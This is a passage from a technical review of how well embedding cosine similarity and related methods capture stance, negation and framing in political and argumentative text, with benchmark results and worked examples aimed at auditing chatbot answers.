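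Frias compared contradictions that were worded similarly with agreements that were worded differently, as in a hard triplet. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task, and at most 0.04 in the other five. When word overlap was similar for contradictions and agreements, the same setups scored between 0.44 and 0.815. Some did better still at distinguishing a complete reversal from a paraphrase that kept just as many of the original words. A BGE encoder scored 0.90 on one task and 0.79 on the other, although BGE-large got only 6 percent of Blair and colleagues' triplets right.

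Some encoders represent reversals, and their cosine scores show it when differences in wording don't hide it. This fits the account of cosine as a sum in which stance is a small term. But the evidence is thin. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, one person labelled them, the texts weren't political, and the confidence interval around the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The setup that the audited software used did no better than guessing, even with overlap held constant.

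The result is also hard to use because auditors can't control how many words two chatbots' answers share. In Frias's data, the cutoff that best separated agreements from contradictions differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between texts that shared many words and texts that shared few. The same cosine could therefore indicate agreement between two answers that share few words and contradiction between two that share many.

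### Asking for a stance by name

Some recent encoders accept an instruction along with the text, which should help them represent the property the user cares about. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether such instructions make embeddings reflect stance. Each query combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. The researchers embedded the query and all the arguments in a collection, then ranked the arguments by their cosine similarity to the query. They examined the top *k* results, where *k* was the number of arguments in the collection that fitted the query.

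The following results are for unmodified encoders on a collection of 598 arguments about 71 claims.

| Encoder | Right topic and stance | Right topic, wrong stance | Wrong topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |

Sparacino and colleagues queried every claim for both sides. An encoder that always found the right topic but ignored stance would therefore return the wrong stance half the time on average. Among results on the right topic, BGE-Large returned the wrong stance 48 percent of the time, Instructor-XL 46 percent and Qwen3 40 percent. The instruction made little difference to the first two encoders and a modest difference to Qwen3, the newest and largest of the three.

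Instructor-XL and Qwen3 did worse on requests for opposing arguments than on requests for supporting ones, while BGE-Large did slightly better on requests for opposing arguments. When given a query for arguments against a claim, Instructor-XL returned more arguments for it (50.7 percent of results) than against it (48.2 percent). This is probably because the query still contains the whole claim, which supporting arguments tend to resemble.

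These errors occurred even though typical pairs of opposing arguments about the same claim had a word overlap of only about 9 percent, far below that of Frias's reversals. This makes the test closer to an audit of chatbot answers than the hard triplets are. The error rate still varied with the texts. Qwen3's wrong-stance rate was 33.5 percent on a larger collection covering 750 claims, and 28.9 percent on arguments written by GPT-5, where more of its results were off topic.

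Sparacino and colleagues tested which words the encoders were responding to by removing one word at a time from the query and recording how much the query's cosine similarity with an argument changed. They added up the sizes of these changes separately for the instruction and the claim. With Qwen3, the words of the claim accounted for 75 percent of the total. This is partly an effect of length, because instructions like "Find statements rejecting" have only three or four words, and a longer claim has more words to remove.

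A second measure avoids this problem by testing only the effect of the words that express the stance. If a query asks for statements rejecting a claim, deleting "rejecting" should raise its similarity to a supporting argument, because the query no longer excludes that argument. With Qwen3, similarity to arguments of the wrong stance rose by an average of only 0.036. After retraining, the rise was more than six times as large.

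The encoder's need to compress each text separately might explain the failure. A reranker avoids that step. It is a slower model that processes the query and one argument together and scores the pair, and the researcher uses the scores to reorder the encoder's results. When Sparacino and colleagues tried Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the overall wrong-stance rate fell only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. Errors fell from 36.3 to 30.5 percent on queries for supporting arguments but rose from 43.0 to 46.5 percent on queries for opposing ones. Processing both texts together evidently isn't enough if the model was trained mainly to find relevant documents.

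### Negation

The simplest way to reverse a statement is to negate it or replace a word with its opposite. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a political example. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. A third sentence, saying there isn't enough evidence to claim that global warming is real, scored 0.72. The denial therefore scored closer to the original than either the emphatic agreement or the expression of doubt.

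*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested negation on a larger scale and in longer texts. It used 2,556 pairs of documents of about 115 words each. The documents in a pair were identical except for a change involving negation, usually about five to ten words long. In one pair, the first document says stainless steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second says it did so throughout those countries. Paid workers wrote two queries for each pair, one that only the first document answers and one that only the second answers. The workers could not use any word that appeared in just one of the documents, so simple word matching wouldn't help.

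An encoder gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries. Guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. None of the encoders that represent each document as a single embedding scored above 12 percent, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 8.1 percent. Three people who tried ten pairs got all of them right.

A score below 25 percent has a different cause here from the low scores on hard triplets. The two documents had nearly identical embeddings, so whichever one scored higher for the first query usually scored higher for the second too, and the encoder got one of the two queries wrong. Suppose document 1 scores 0.03 higher than document 2 for the first query and 0.01 higher for the second. The encoder fails the pair, even though changing the query moved the gap by 0.02 in the right direction.

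*NSFL* (2026) describes a method that adds that movement a second time, which would put document 2 ahead by 0.01 in this example. On NevIR, this raised accuracy on individual queries by 7 to 10.5 percentage points and accuracy on pairs by 19 to 25. The encoders evidently captured the negation, but too weakly to change the ranking. Using the method requires having both versions of the query and knowing which one is negated, so a researcher who has only two chatbot answers and their cosine similarity can't apply it.

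Encoders have similar trouble with requests to leave something out. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 3,452 such queries, including one for science-fiction films released in 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. Encoders with ordinary search training ranked the right document above the excluded one 54 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for keyword search and 50 percent for guessing. The encoders did better after training on a more varied set of questions, which Zhang and colleagues think contained more exclusions. So an encoder's sensitivity to this kind of meaning depends partly on how often its training data required it.

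### Tone

A small test by the GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage worldwide, examined tone rather than negation. GDELT took 14 computer-generated passages about inflation, seven describing its benefits and seven its harms. It used embeddings from Google's Vertex service to rank them by similarity in two searches, one for positive passages and one for negative ones. In the search for positive passages, the top three results were positive, but the next three were negative. In the search for negative passages, the top result was positive.

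In the second search, all eight long passages (roughly 1,700 to 2,400 characters) ranked above all six short ones, and the long passages alternated between positive and negative down the ranking. Length, or something that went with it, affected these scores much more than tone. Google's ordinary sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, perfectly separated the positive passages from the negative ones in the same set.

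GDELT's post is undated and doesn't give the embedding model's version, and 14 passages on one subject can't establish much. The test is still a useful illustration because the passages differ in more than a few words. Those about harms mention things like eroded savings, and those about benefits mention growth and investment. The difference in length was enough to hide this difference in content, even though an encoder might be expected to separate the passages on content alone.

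### Newer encoders

Most of the worst scores come from encoders that are several years old. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reran the negation test with newer ones. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small got 16.2 percent of pairs right and text-embedding-3-large got 22.6 percent. GritLM-7B did best at 39.0 percent, nearly five times the score of all-mpnet-base-v2. It is built on a large language model and can generate text as well as embed it. Other encoders built on similar language models scored 20 percent or less, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

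On the same test, one reranker reached 65.2 percent, and OpenAI's language model o3-mini, prompted to rank the two documents, reached 77.3 percent. Reading texts together can therefore help a lot, though it helped the Qwen3 reranker only a little in finding opposing arguments.

*Reproducing NevIR* does not cover the encoders released since early 2025. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests two of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, in a harder setting. It starts from six search collections and adds rewritten documents in which a language model has negated some of the facts. If an encoder can't tell these from the originals, they will push useful documents out of the top results.

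With Qwen3, the share of required information covered by the top 20 results fell by 0.07 to 0.25, depending on the collection. With BM25, a standard keyword method, it fell by 0.05 to 0.23. Qwen3's loss was at least as large as BM25's on all six collections, and the Jina encoder's was larger than BM25's on five. These encoders are much better than keyword search at finding relevant documents, but they were no better at keeping out contradictory ones.

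Newer encoders also show no clear advantage in predicting which statements people will prefer. Blair and colleagues tested 25 encoders on their ordinary triplets. Voyage-4-large, a commercial encoder released in January 2026, got 60.5 percent right, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 62.9 percent. Sentence-T5-XL, a 2022 design, did better than both, with 65.2 percent. Blair and colleagues ran the hard triplets only on the four older encoders, so their results don't show how much the newer ones have improved when wording and stance conflict.

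The newer results show a partial improvement. The best encoder's score in the negation tests rose from well below chance to somewhat above it, and Qwen3 responds a little to a stated stance. But 40 percent of Qwen3's on-topic results still have the wrong stance, not far below the 50 percent expected from an encoder that ignores stance.

### From stance to framing

None of these experiments varies a text's framing while holding its stance fixed. The hard triplets come closest, because the agreeing rewrites were supposed to use new framing. In the prompt's example, the original opinion is that renewable energy "must be prioritized above all else", and the agreeing rewrite begins "Fossil fuel dependence is our greatest threat". Both texts support clean power, but the second presents the issue as a danger to escape and so, in Entman's terms, defines the problem differently.

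A low cosine between those two texts is an error if a researcher wants to measure agreement, but it may be correct if they want to measure framing. The 6 and 8 percent scores therefore can't be read as failure rates for detecting framing. They also don't show that cosine detects framing, because Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o change the framing and the vocabulary together, and either change could have lowered the score.

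Changes in the strength of a statement, which are common in chatbot audits, offer some indirect evidence. For example, one model's answer may be that a government must act and another's that it should consider acting. Frias compared the cosine scores of several kinds of edit that alter an instruction's meaning with those of faithful rewrites. For negations, the AUROC was about 0.44 in two sets of texts, a little worse than guessing. For edits that weakened an obligation, such as changing "must" to "should", it was 0 in one set and 0.125 in the other, meaning that the weakened instructions nearly always scored closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did. These results come from the one encoder in the audited software, which was among the weakest in the study, but they suggest that cosine similarity can be even worse at detecting a softened position than a reversed one.

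Frias's four-variant design could test framing directly if the variants differed in frame and not in stance. Answer A supports a higher minimum wage because "that is only fair to the people who work in its shops". A near-copy could keep the stance and most of the words but change the reason from fairness to profit, saying "that is only good business for the people who own its shops". A paraphrase could keep the appeal to fairness and replace most of the wording. A measure of framing should place the paraphrase closer to A than the near-copy is. Given how strongly wording affected the scores in the stance tests, many encoders would probably place the near-copy closer. The other two variants would show whether the encoders detect the frame at all when the amount of rewording is the same.

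## Tests on human-written political texts with known labels

Several research groups have tested automated measures on ordinary political writing, from tweets to party manifestos, comparing the results with human coders' labels or with experts' views of where parties stand. Unlike in the controlled tests, researchers did not decide how far wording and stance would conflict in these texts. The texts are a more realistic test than hard triplets, but success on them is harder to interpret. Topic, vocabulary, stance and framing vary together in ordinary political writing, so a method may reach the right answer through any of them.

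### Corpora labelled for frames

Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) published the most widely used collection, *The Media Frames Corpus*. It began with several thousand news articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, and later versions added gun control, the death penalty and climate change. Coders labelled the articles with the 15 categories of the Policy Frames Codebook, such as "Economic" or "Fairness and Equality", and also chose a primary frame for each article.

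Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) tested models on this corpus in *Generalizability of Media Frames*. They trained two networks, XLM-RoBERTa and Multilingual-E5, on 21,751 labelled examples to identify a text's primary frame. On new examples, the networks were correct 67 and 66 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 21 percent for always guessing the most common frame. GPT-4o, given only a prompt with short coding guidelines, was correct 46 percent of the time.

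Multilingual-E5 is an embedding model, but its score came after training that adjusted the whole network, so its original embeddings may not have separated the 15 frame categories. XLM-RoBERTa did just as well without having first been trained to compare sentences, so a network can evidently learn the categories from thousands of examples.

The networks generalized only partly to new material. On 300 Brazilian news articles, their accuracy fell to 53 and 56 percent, even though an answer now counted as correct if it matched either of two coders. GPT-4o scored 59 percent on the same articles. The labels may also be unreliable. A Brazilian coder read a headline about student *bolsas* (scholarships) as about policy, while a Portuguese coder associated the word with the stock exchange and chose Economic.

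The Gun Violence Frame Corpus covers news headlines on a single issue, with labels such as "2nd Amendment", "Politics" and "Public Opinion". Angus and O'Neill point out that the labels in both corpora are dimensions of an issue, not views of it. A headline defending gun ownership and one attacking it could both get the "2nd Amendment" label. A classifier with high accuracy on such labels can tell which aspect of an issue a text discusses. Differences in aspect should also be the easiest framing differences to detect with cosine similarity.

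Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens (2021), in *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media*, labelled views as well as dimensions. The 4,500 tweets in their dataset came in equal numbers from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Coders applied 14 general policy frames, 11 frames specific to immigration and two narrative frames (a particular event or a broader pattern). The immigration frames present immigrants as victims, heroes or threats, such as threats to jobs.

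The best classifier was a RoBERTa network trained on 3,600 of the tweets. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed frames and false alarms, was 0.81 for narrative frames, 0.71 for general policy frames and 0.55 for immigration frames. The immigration score was low partly because only about half the tweets had an immigration frame, so the network had fewer examples to learn from. Mendelsohn and colleagues also think immigration frames are inherently harder to detect. As with answers A and C, tweets about crimes by immigrants and tweets about hate crimes against immigrants can use very similar language, though the first group presents immigrants as a threat and the second as victims.

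The harder labels are also more politically informative. According to Daffara and colleagues' summary of the results, the general Cultural Identity frame was only slightly more common in liberal tweets, but the two immigration frames closest to it clearly separated liberals from conservatives. Liberals praised cultural diversity, while conservatives warned about national cohesion. A measure that captured only general frames would have missed most of that difference.

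Mendelsohn and colleagues' classifiers for general and immigration frames were also more accurate on tweets by American conservatives than on tweets by liberals. This fits earlier research that found conservative media more uniform in their framing. If a classifier misses more frames in one group of texts, or in one AI model's answers, than in another, its frame counts will differ even where the framing is the same.

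### Similarity scores on arguments and opinions

Two older studies compared similarity scores directly with human labels. Reimers and Gurevych used the argument pairs described earlier, on which the trained Sentence-BERT scored 0.74 for familiar topics and 0.51 for a new one. Their paper describes this drop as about 7 points, but it is about 23. The gap between Sentence-BERT and the higher-scoring BERT on new topics was about 7 points.

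Reimers and Gurevych think BERT leads because it processes both arguments together and can compare them word by word. But BERT also lost about 18 points on new topics, so compressing each argument into one embedding can account for only a small part of Sentence-BERT's drop. They suggest that Sentence-BERT would need more than two training topics to match BERT. A measure that works well on gun control and the death penalty may therefore need rechecking before anyone uses it on the minimum wage.

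Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions*, wanted a measure that would distinguish opinions and not just texts. In one example, a viewer of a presidential debate says that Hillary Clinton looked presidential and Donald Trump manipulative, and another viewer says the same with the names swapped. The two viewers use the same words to express opposite opinions. In another example, two people support Brexit. One expects economic loss but thinks lower immigration is worth it, while the other expects prosperity and more immigrants. They take the same stance but, like answers A and B, give different reasons.

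The researchers assembled 18 sets of opinions, each with 18 to 116 opinions on one topic. They measured the distance between every two opinions in a set, used a clustering program to sort the opinions into groups, and compared the groups with the human labels. In nearly all the sets, the labels were "for" and "against". They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random sorting.

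Cosine similarity between BERT embeddings scored an average of 0.08, and weighted word counts scored 0.09. For two groups of equal size, the index is roughly (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of opinions sorted correctly, so 0.08 corresponds to about 64 percent. The researchers' own measure finds the subjects each opinion mentions and compares the positive and negative words near them. Two versions of it averaged 0.20 and 0.22, or about 73 percent.

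Text similarity did work on a few topics, including trade unions, where both BERT and word counts scored 0.44. The two sides in that set were easy to tell apart by vocabulary because the phrase "collective bargaining" appeared in 60 percent of the claims on one side and in none on the other.

Only one set came close to testing framing. It contained 25 opinions on abolishing the Seanad, the upper house of Ireland's parliament, which an expert had sorted into three groups: abolish it, reform it instead, or keep it until the lower house had been reformed. The last two groups share a stance but differ in their reasons. BERT scored 0.03 on this set. Word counts scored 0.23, helped by the word "democracy", which appeared in only one group. The researchers' measure scored 0.54, but we can't conclude much from 25 texts.

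### What a trained classifier can find

Gurukar and colleagues also represented each opinion by its BERT distances to all the others, and trained a classifier on 70 percent of the opinions. On the 72 opinions about video games, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.84, although clustering on the same distances had an index of 0.08. Each test used only about 22 opinions, and the same approach reached an F1 of only 0.46 on the Seanad opinions. Still, the distances about video games clearly held more information about stance than the clusters showed.

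The worked example with topic, wording and stance parts helps explain how this can happen. Cosine similarity adds up the products of all the entries with equal weight. A simple classifier such as logistic regression instead computes

score = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

for an embedding *u*, and learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled texts. In the worked example the stance part had a squared length of 0.05, so we can write it as a single entry of about 0.22 for texts on the anchor's side and −0.22 for texts on the other. A classifier with all its weight on that entry labels every text correctly. Cosine similarity still gives the contradiction 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.85. Both methods use the same embeddings, but the classifier has learned which part to look at.

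A poor cosine result is therefore not evidence that an embedding lacks information about framing. High classifier accuracy on frame labels also does not justify comparing chatbots by raw cosine, because the classifier is a different measure.

Angus and O'Neill measured how much labelled text such a classifier needs. They had a language model write sentences for two contrasting framings of each of four topics: dog ownership, climate change, domestic violence and misogyny. For climate change, the framings were acceptance and denial of the science. They ran 192 experiments with five methods. Three methods trained a logistic regression classifier on word-count vectors, averaged word vectors or OpenAI's embeddings. The other two were paired completion, which is their own technique, and prompting a language model for a label.

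The following are average F1 scores on the three more serious topics for classifiers trained on different numbers of sentences.

| Input to the classifier | 10 sentences | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

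GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.93 when its prompt included a summary or a few examples of each framing, and 0.96 with a longer list of examples. With 500 labelled sentences, the larger embedding model matched GPT-4's score with the shorter prompts. It came close with 200 but was far behind with ten. Its embeddings have 3,072 entries, so many sets of weights will separate ten sentences perfectly by accident. The classifier needs more examples to rule out the sets that don't work on new sentences.

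Two features of the data limit what we can conclude about framing. Most of the contrasting framings also differed in stance, as acceptance and denial of climate science do, so the classifier may have relied on stance alone. The two sides' vocabularies must also have differed a good deal, because word counts reached 0.82 with 500 sentences, and embeddings added 0.11. A fairer test of framing would use texts like A and B, which agree on the policy but give different reasons.

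### Paired completion

Angus and O'Neill designed a technique for researchers who have only a handful of example texts. It uses a language model's ability to assign a probability to any text by estimating how likely each word is given the words before it. Multiplying these word probabilities gives a tiny number, so it is easier to add their logarithms. The sum is the text's log-probability.

The researcher starts with a few sentences that express framing 1 and a few that express framing 2. The text to be classified, *x*, goes after a sentence *s*₁ from the first set, and the model gives the log-probability of *x* in that position. The same text then goes after a sentence *s*₂ from the second set. The measure is the difference:

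Δ = log P(*x* | *s*₁) − log P(*x* | *s*₂)

In their example, *x* says that dog owners have lower blood pressure and less stress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its log-probability is −40 after "Owning a dog will improve your life" and −43 after a sentence saying a dog will ruin your life. Then Δ is 3, so the text is about 20 (*e*³) times as likely after the first sentence. Rare words lower a text's probability after either sentence, but taking the difference largely cancels this out. The sign of Δ also shows which framing the text is closer to, which a cosine between two answers cannot show.

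The technique relies only on the model's prediction that writers will stay consistent, and does not ask the model to judge framing. For example, a writer who has just praised dogs seldom goes on to complain about them. Angus and O'Neill expected the technique to work best with base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

On the synthetic sentences, the best version of paired completion, which used Mixtral-8x7B with two priming sentences, scored 0.90. The larger embedding model trained on 100 labelled sentences scored the same. GPT-4 scored slightly higher, at 0.93, but cost much more than paired completion. The smallest model tested, babbage-002, scored under 0.80.

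They then tried paired completion on 450 of Mendelsohn and colleagues' tweets. For each of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 immigration frames, the task was to decide which of the two frames a tweet had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the priming sentences from the frames' descriptions. The results were very uneven, with an F1 of 0.87 for distinguishing immigrants as a threat to public order from immigrants as a threat to national cohesion, but 0.09 for distinguishing immigrants as victims of the global economy from immigrants as victims of humanitarian hardship.

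The descriptions of the last two frames overlap heavily, since one mentions poverty and inequality and the other economic and social suffering. Angus and O'Neill see some indication that the technique does better when the two frames present immigrants in different roles, such as victims and heroes. But their best result came from two threat frames, one about lawbreaking and disease and the other about culture. The difference in subject matter may therefore have helped the technique, as it would help cosine similarity.

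Average F1 scores by type of frame ranged from 0.43 to 0.65. Angus and O'Neill compare them with the 0.55 that Mendelsohn and colleagues' trained classifier reached on the same 11 frames. This comparison favors paired completion, because choosing between two frames is easier than finding the right ones among 11. Random guessing between two equally common frames gives an F1 of about 0.5. Some pairs also had very few tweets, in one case nine. This second test did not include the embedding classifiers, so their good results come only from synthetic text.

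Angus and O'Neill also checked each method for bias, a tendency to mislabel one framing more often than the other. If a method mislabeled 10 percent of climate-denial texts as acceptance but only 2 percent of acceptance texts as denial, a collection with equal numbers of both would look more accepting than it was. None of the embedding classifiers showed a statistically significant bias. This may be partly because they were trained on balanced examples, which a researcher with real texts often won't have. The best versions of paired completion showed less bias than the best prompted models, including GPT-4.

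The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have since been released. Later comparisons have used other tasks. On the Media Frames Corpus, as described above, the trained networks did much better than GPT-4o. *Computational frame analysis revisited* tested several kinds of model on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Human coders consistently did better than the generative models, and smaller trained models sometimes did too. Both comparisons are from 2025 and don't include the strongest models of 2026, so they probably understate what prompting can now do.

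### From single pairs to groups of texts

Embeddings are much better suited to comparing groups of texts, such as all the answers from each of two models, than to judging a single pair. *One Word, Two Sides* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2022) tested whether BERT represents a word differently when opposing sides use it, for example "mask" in tweets for and against compulsory face masks. The study used four collections of tweets and arguments with stance labels, covering 83 targets.

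For each target, they randomly split each side's sentences into two halves. Within each half, they averaged BERT's vectors for each word across all its occurrences, then computed the cosine similarity between halves for the words both contained. If the vectors reflect stance, two halves from the same side should be more alike than two halves from opposite sides. This held in 99 percent of 332 comparisons.

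The differences were nevertheless tiny. Comparisons within a side differed from comparisons between sides by an average of 0.047. Two comparisons of the same type, which should ideally give equal results, differed by 0.013. This second figure indicates how much difference chance alone produces, and researchers can get a similar baseline for any collection of texts by splitting it at random.

Average similarity over many pairs of texts can reveal a difference between political sides that a single pair does not, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the embedding of every text on a topic is the sum of three perpendicular parts. The first, with a squared length of 0.50, is common to all the texts. The second, with a squared length of 0.02, is the same for all texts on one side and reversed for those on the other. The third, with a squared length of 0.48, is unique to each text. Two texts from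 the same side then have an average cosine of 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52, and two from opposite sides have an average of 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. If the unique parts point in random directions across 100 dimensions, the cosine of a single pair varies with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is enough to hide the 0.04 gap between the averages.

When the embeddings of 100 texts from each group are averaged before the comparison, the parts peculiar to individual texts mostly cancel, and their squared length shrinks from 0.48 to 0.0048. The cosine is then 0.52/0.5248, or 0.99, for two groups from the same side and 0.48/0.5248, or 0.91, for groups from opposite sides. The gap doubles to about 0.08, and the chance variation shrinks to about 0.001. The embeddings themselves are no better, so a score for any single pair of texts is as unreliable as before.

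The calculation assumes that the members of a group share only their topic and their side, but they may have other things in common. Garí Soler and colleagues compared how the two sides use the same words, so a difference in vocabulary alone can't explain the result. A difference in what the sides were discussing when they used those words still could. For example, opponents of zoos may mostly write "animal" in sentences about cages, and supporters in sentences about conservation. That could count as framing, since each side selects the aspects that suit it, but the score alone doesn't establish that it is.

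### Distances between parties

Political scientists have long tried to estimate parties' political positions from their texts. Early programs such as Wordscores and Wordfish used word frequencies. *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (2019) points out that the number of words two texts shared therefore directly determined how far apart the parties appeared. Embeddings offered a possible fix because they can capture similarities in meaning between different words. Party texts are a good test of embeddings because expert surveys and hand-coded manifestos provide independent estimates of how far apart the parties are.

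In *Toeing the Party Line*, Maurer, Ceron and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence of what can go wrong. They collected tweets by candidates of the six main German parties, about 442,000 from the election year 2017 and 795,000 from 2021. They measured the distance between each pair of parties in these tweets and compared it with the distance calculated from hand-coded manifestos. Their main encoder was a version of Sentence-BERT that they had trained further to place tweets that shared a hashtag close together.

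Averaging the cosine distances between all the tweets of one party and all the tweets of another gave a correlation of 0.35 with the manifesto distances in both years. Comparing only tweets that shared a hashtag, then averaging the results over hashtags, raised the correlation to 0.80 for 2017 and 0.82 for 2021. The tweets and the embeddings were the same, so the whole improvement came from matching the tweets by hashtag.

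A difference in topics can distort the plain average. Suppose two tweets have a cosine of 0.6 if they are on the same topic and 0.2 if they are not, whichever party they come from. One party devotes 80 percent of its tweets to climate and 20 percent to migration, and the other does the reverse. Random pairs of tweets from the first party share a topic 68 percent of the time, so their average cosine is 0.47. Random pairs with one tweet from each party share a topic 32 percent of the time, so their average is 0.33. The parties look different even though, by assumption, they write about each topic in the same way.

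The mix of topics also affected Maurer and colleagues' better method. When they used tweets from one month at a time, the correlation fell below 0.5 in several months, including April 2021, when a hashtag about a COVID-19 bill was 8.5 times as common as usual.

Matching topics alone was not enough. Even when the researchers compared tweets within hashtags, unmodified Sentence-BERT had correlations of −0.46 for 2017 and 0.37 for 2021. These figures are rough because six parties form only 15 pairs, and neither was statistically significant. But they don't support using an off-the-shelf encoder on short, allusive political texts.

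The same unmodified encoder did much better on manifestos. Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Additive manifesto decomposition*, sorted the sentences of the six parties' 2021 manifestos into 13 policy domains, such as "military and peace". They measured the distance between parties within each domain and averaged the results, weighting every domain equally. These distances correlated at 0.80 with the hand-coded ones. FastText, a much simpler method that averages word vectors, also reached 0.80. Ceron and colleagues suspect it did so well because it was comparing sentences on the same theme.

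Their main results include no version without the split, so they don't show how much it contributed. The quality of the split did matter. When a classifier that was right about 64 percent of the time assigned the domains instead of human coders, the unmodified encoder's correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.71, and its correlation with a standard left–right index fell from 0.91 to 0.56.

Splitting by domain is also more informative. The far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke were far apart on immigration but had much in common on education and technology, which a single overall distance would hide. Similarly, a single cosine between two chatbots' answers might hide that they agree on a policy's costs but disagree about its fairness.

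The hand-coded distances in both German studies are limited too, because they mix stance with emphasis. They are calculated from the share of each manifesto that falls into each of the coders' categories. Some categories include a stance, such as support for the military, but others record only the subject, so two parties can be far apart because they emphasise different things. A high correlation with these distances shows that embeddings can reproduce the mixture, but not how well they capture either stance or emphasis alone.

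In a study of framing, the mix of topics is sometimes part of what researchers want to measure. Whether a party tweets about climate or migration is agenda-setting, but if two answers to the same question about immigration differ because one discusses crime and the other farm labour, that difference is part of their framing. Comparing the answers only within subtopics would remove it. Researchers need to decide whether to measure how much space each model gives each subtopic or how the models differ within a subtopic, and they could report the two separately.

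### Style, and adjusting for it

Texts on the same topic can still differ in style. In *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties*, Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues (2023) applied dozens of similarity measures to 41 Polish party programmes from 2001 to 2019 and compared the results with surveys in which experts had placed the parties on several scales. On the economic left–right scale, word frequencies, an older and simpler method, correlated better with the expert surveys (0.48 to 0.59) than sentence embeddings did (0.31 to 0.41).

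Boratyn and colleagues also included stylometric measures, which scholars use to identify the author of a text. These measures rely on the 50 to 200 most frequent words, many of them conjunctions and prepositions, and they barely correlated with the parties' economic positions (0.14 to 0.21). Yet the sentence embeddings had a correlation of 0.79 with these style measures, compared with 0.52 for word frequencies. This is only a hint that a good part of what the embeddings captured was style, because the 0.79 comes from comparing whole groups of measures, which tends to produce higher figures than comparing two single measures.

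Embedding regression offers a way to separate such influences when there are many texts. Ordinary regression predicts one number, such as income, from characteristics such as age and education. Embedding regression predicts a whole vector, for example the embedding of the words around "immigration" in a speech, from characteristics of the speaker or the text:

embedding = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × party + *b*₂ × length + error

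Each *b* is a vector, and the length of *b*₁ indicates how differently the two parties use the word after controlling for text length. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the party labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a *b*₁ at least as long as the real one.

Work of this kind often uses "à la carte" embeddings, which average pretrained vectors for the words around a term and then apply a fixed adjustment. They are quick to compute but need plenty of text. Garí Soler and colleagues tested several kinds of vector on 3 to 25 occurrences of a word, and the à la carte embeddings reflected its meaning much less accurately than BERT's vectors. Their accuracy was still improving at 25 occurrences.

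Regression can adjust only for characteristics that vary separately from the one under study. Both parties have some long speeches and some short ones, so regression can separate the effects of party and length. If each of two chatbots always writes in its own style, adding style to the regression wouldn't help, because neither model's framing ever appears in the other's style.

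## Experiments that retrain or adjust embeddings

An embedding can hold information about stance that cosine similarity barely reflects, because cosine gives topic and wording the same weight as everything else. Several research groups have tried to correct this, either by training an encoder further on texts that should make it more sensitive to stance or by transforming its embeddings without changing the encoder. These methods often work, though usually with some drawback. Most of them target stance, and improving a measure of stance may make it worse at measuring framing.

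### Training on debates

In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) fine-tuned existing sentence encoders, meaning they trained them further, on arguments for and against controversial claims. The arguments came from Kialo, a debate website where users attach supporting and opposing arguments to a claim, and further arguments to those. They used this structure to label pairs of texts as agreeing or disagreeing. An argument agrees with a claim it supports and disagrees with one it attacks, and two arguments that support the same claim count as agreeing with each other. Starting from all-mpnet-base-v2, they trained the encoder to place agreeing texts close together and opposing texts further apart.

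Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks it already did well. When Ghafouri and colleagues updated all of the encoder's weights, its rank correlation with human ratings on a standard similarity test fell from 0.83 to 0.63 or lower. When they instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, the correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.83.

They then searched tweets by members of the US Congress for those most similar to "Abortion is healthcare". Democrats' share of the results was 76 percent with the original encoder and 91 percent with the fine-tuned one. For "Abortion is murder", Republicans' share rose from 67 to 80 percent.

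The model did less well in Blair and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 25 encoders on ordinary triplets from online deliberation. It averaged 58.5 percent accuracy, only 0.7 points above the unmodified all-mpnet-base-v2, and 14 general-purpose encoders scored higher. The difference between the two models varied widely by dataset. On the Seattle minimum wage dataset, which has only 13 participants, accuracy rose from 54.4 to 68.1 percent. On a survey about chatbot personalization, it fell from 60.4 to 36.4 percent, well below chance. Without that survey, the average gain would have been about 3 points.

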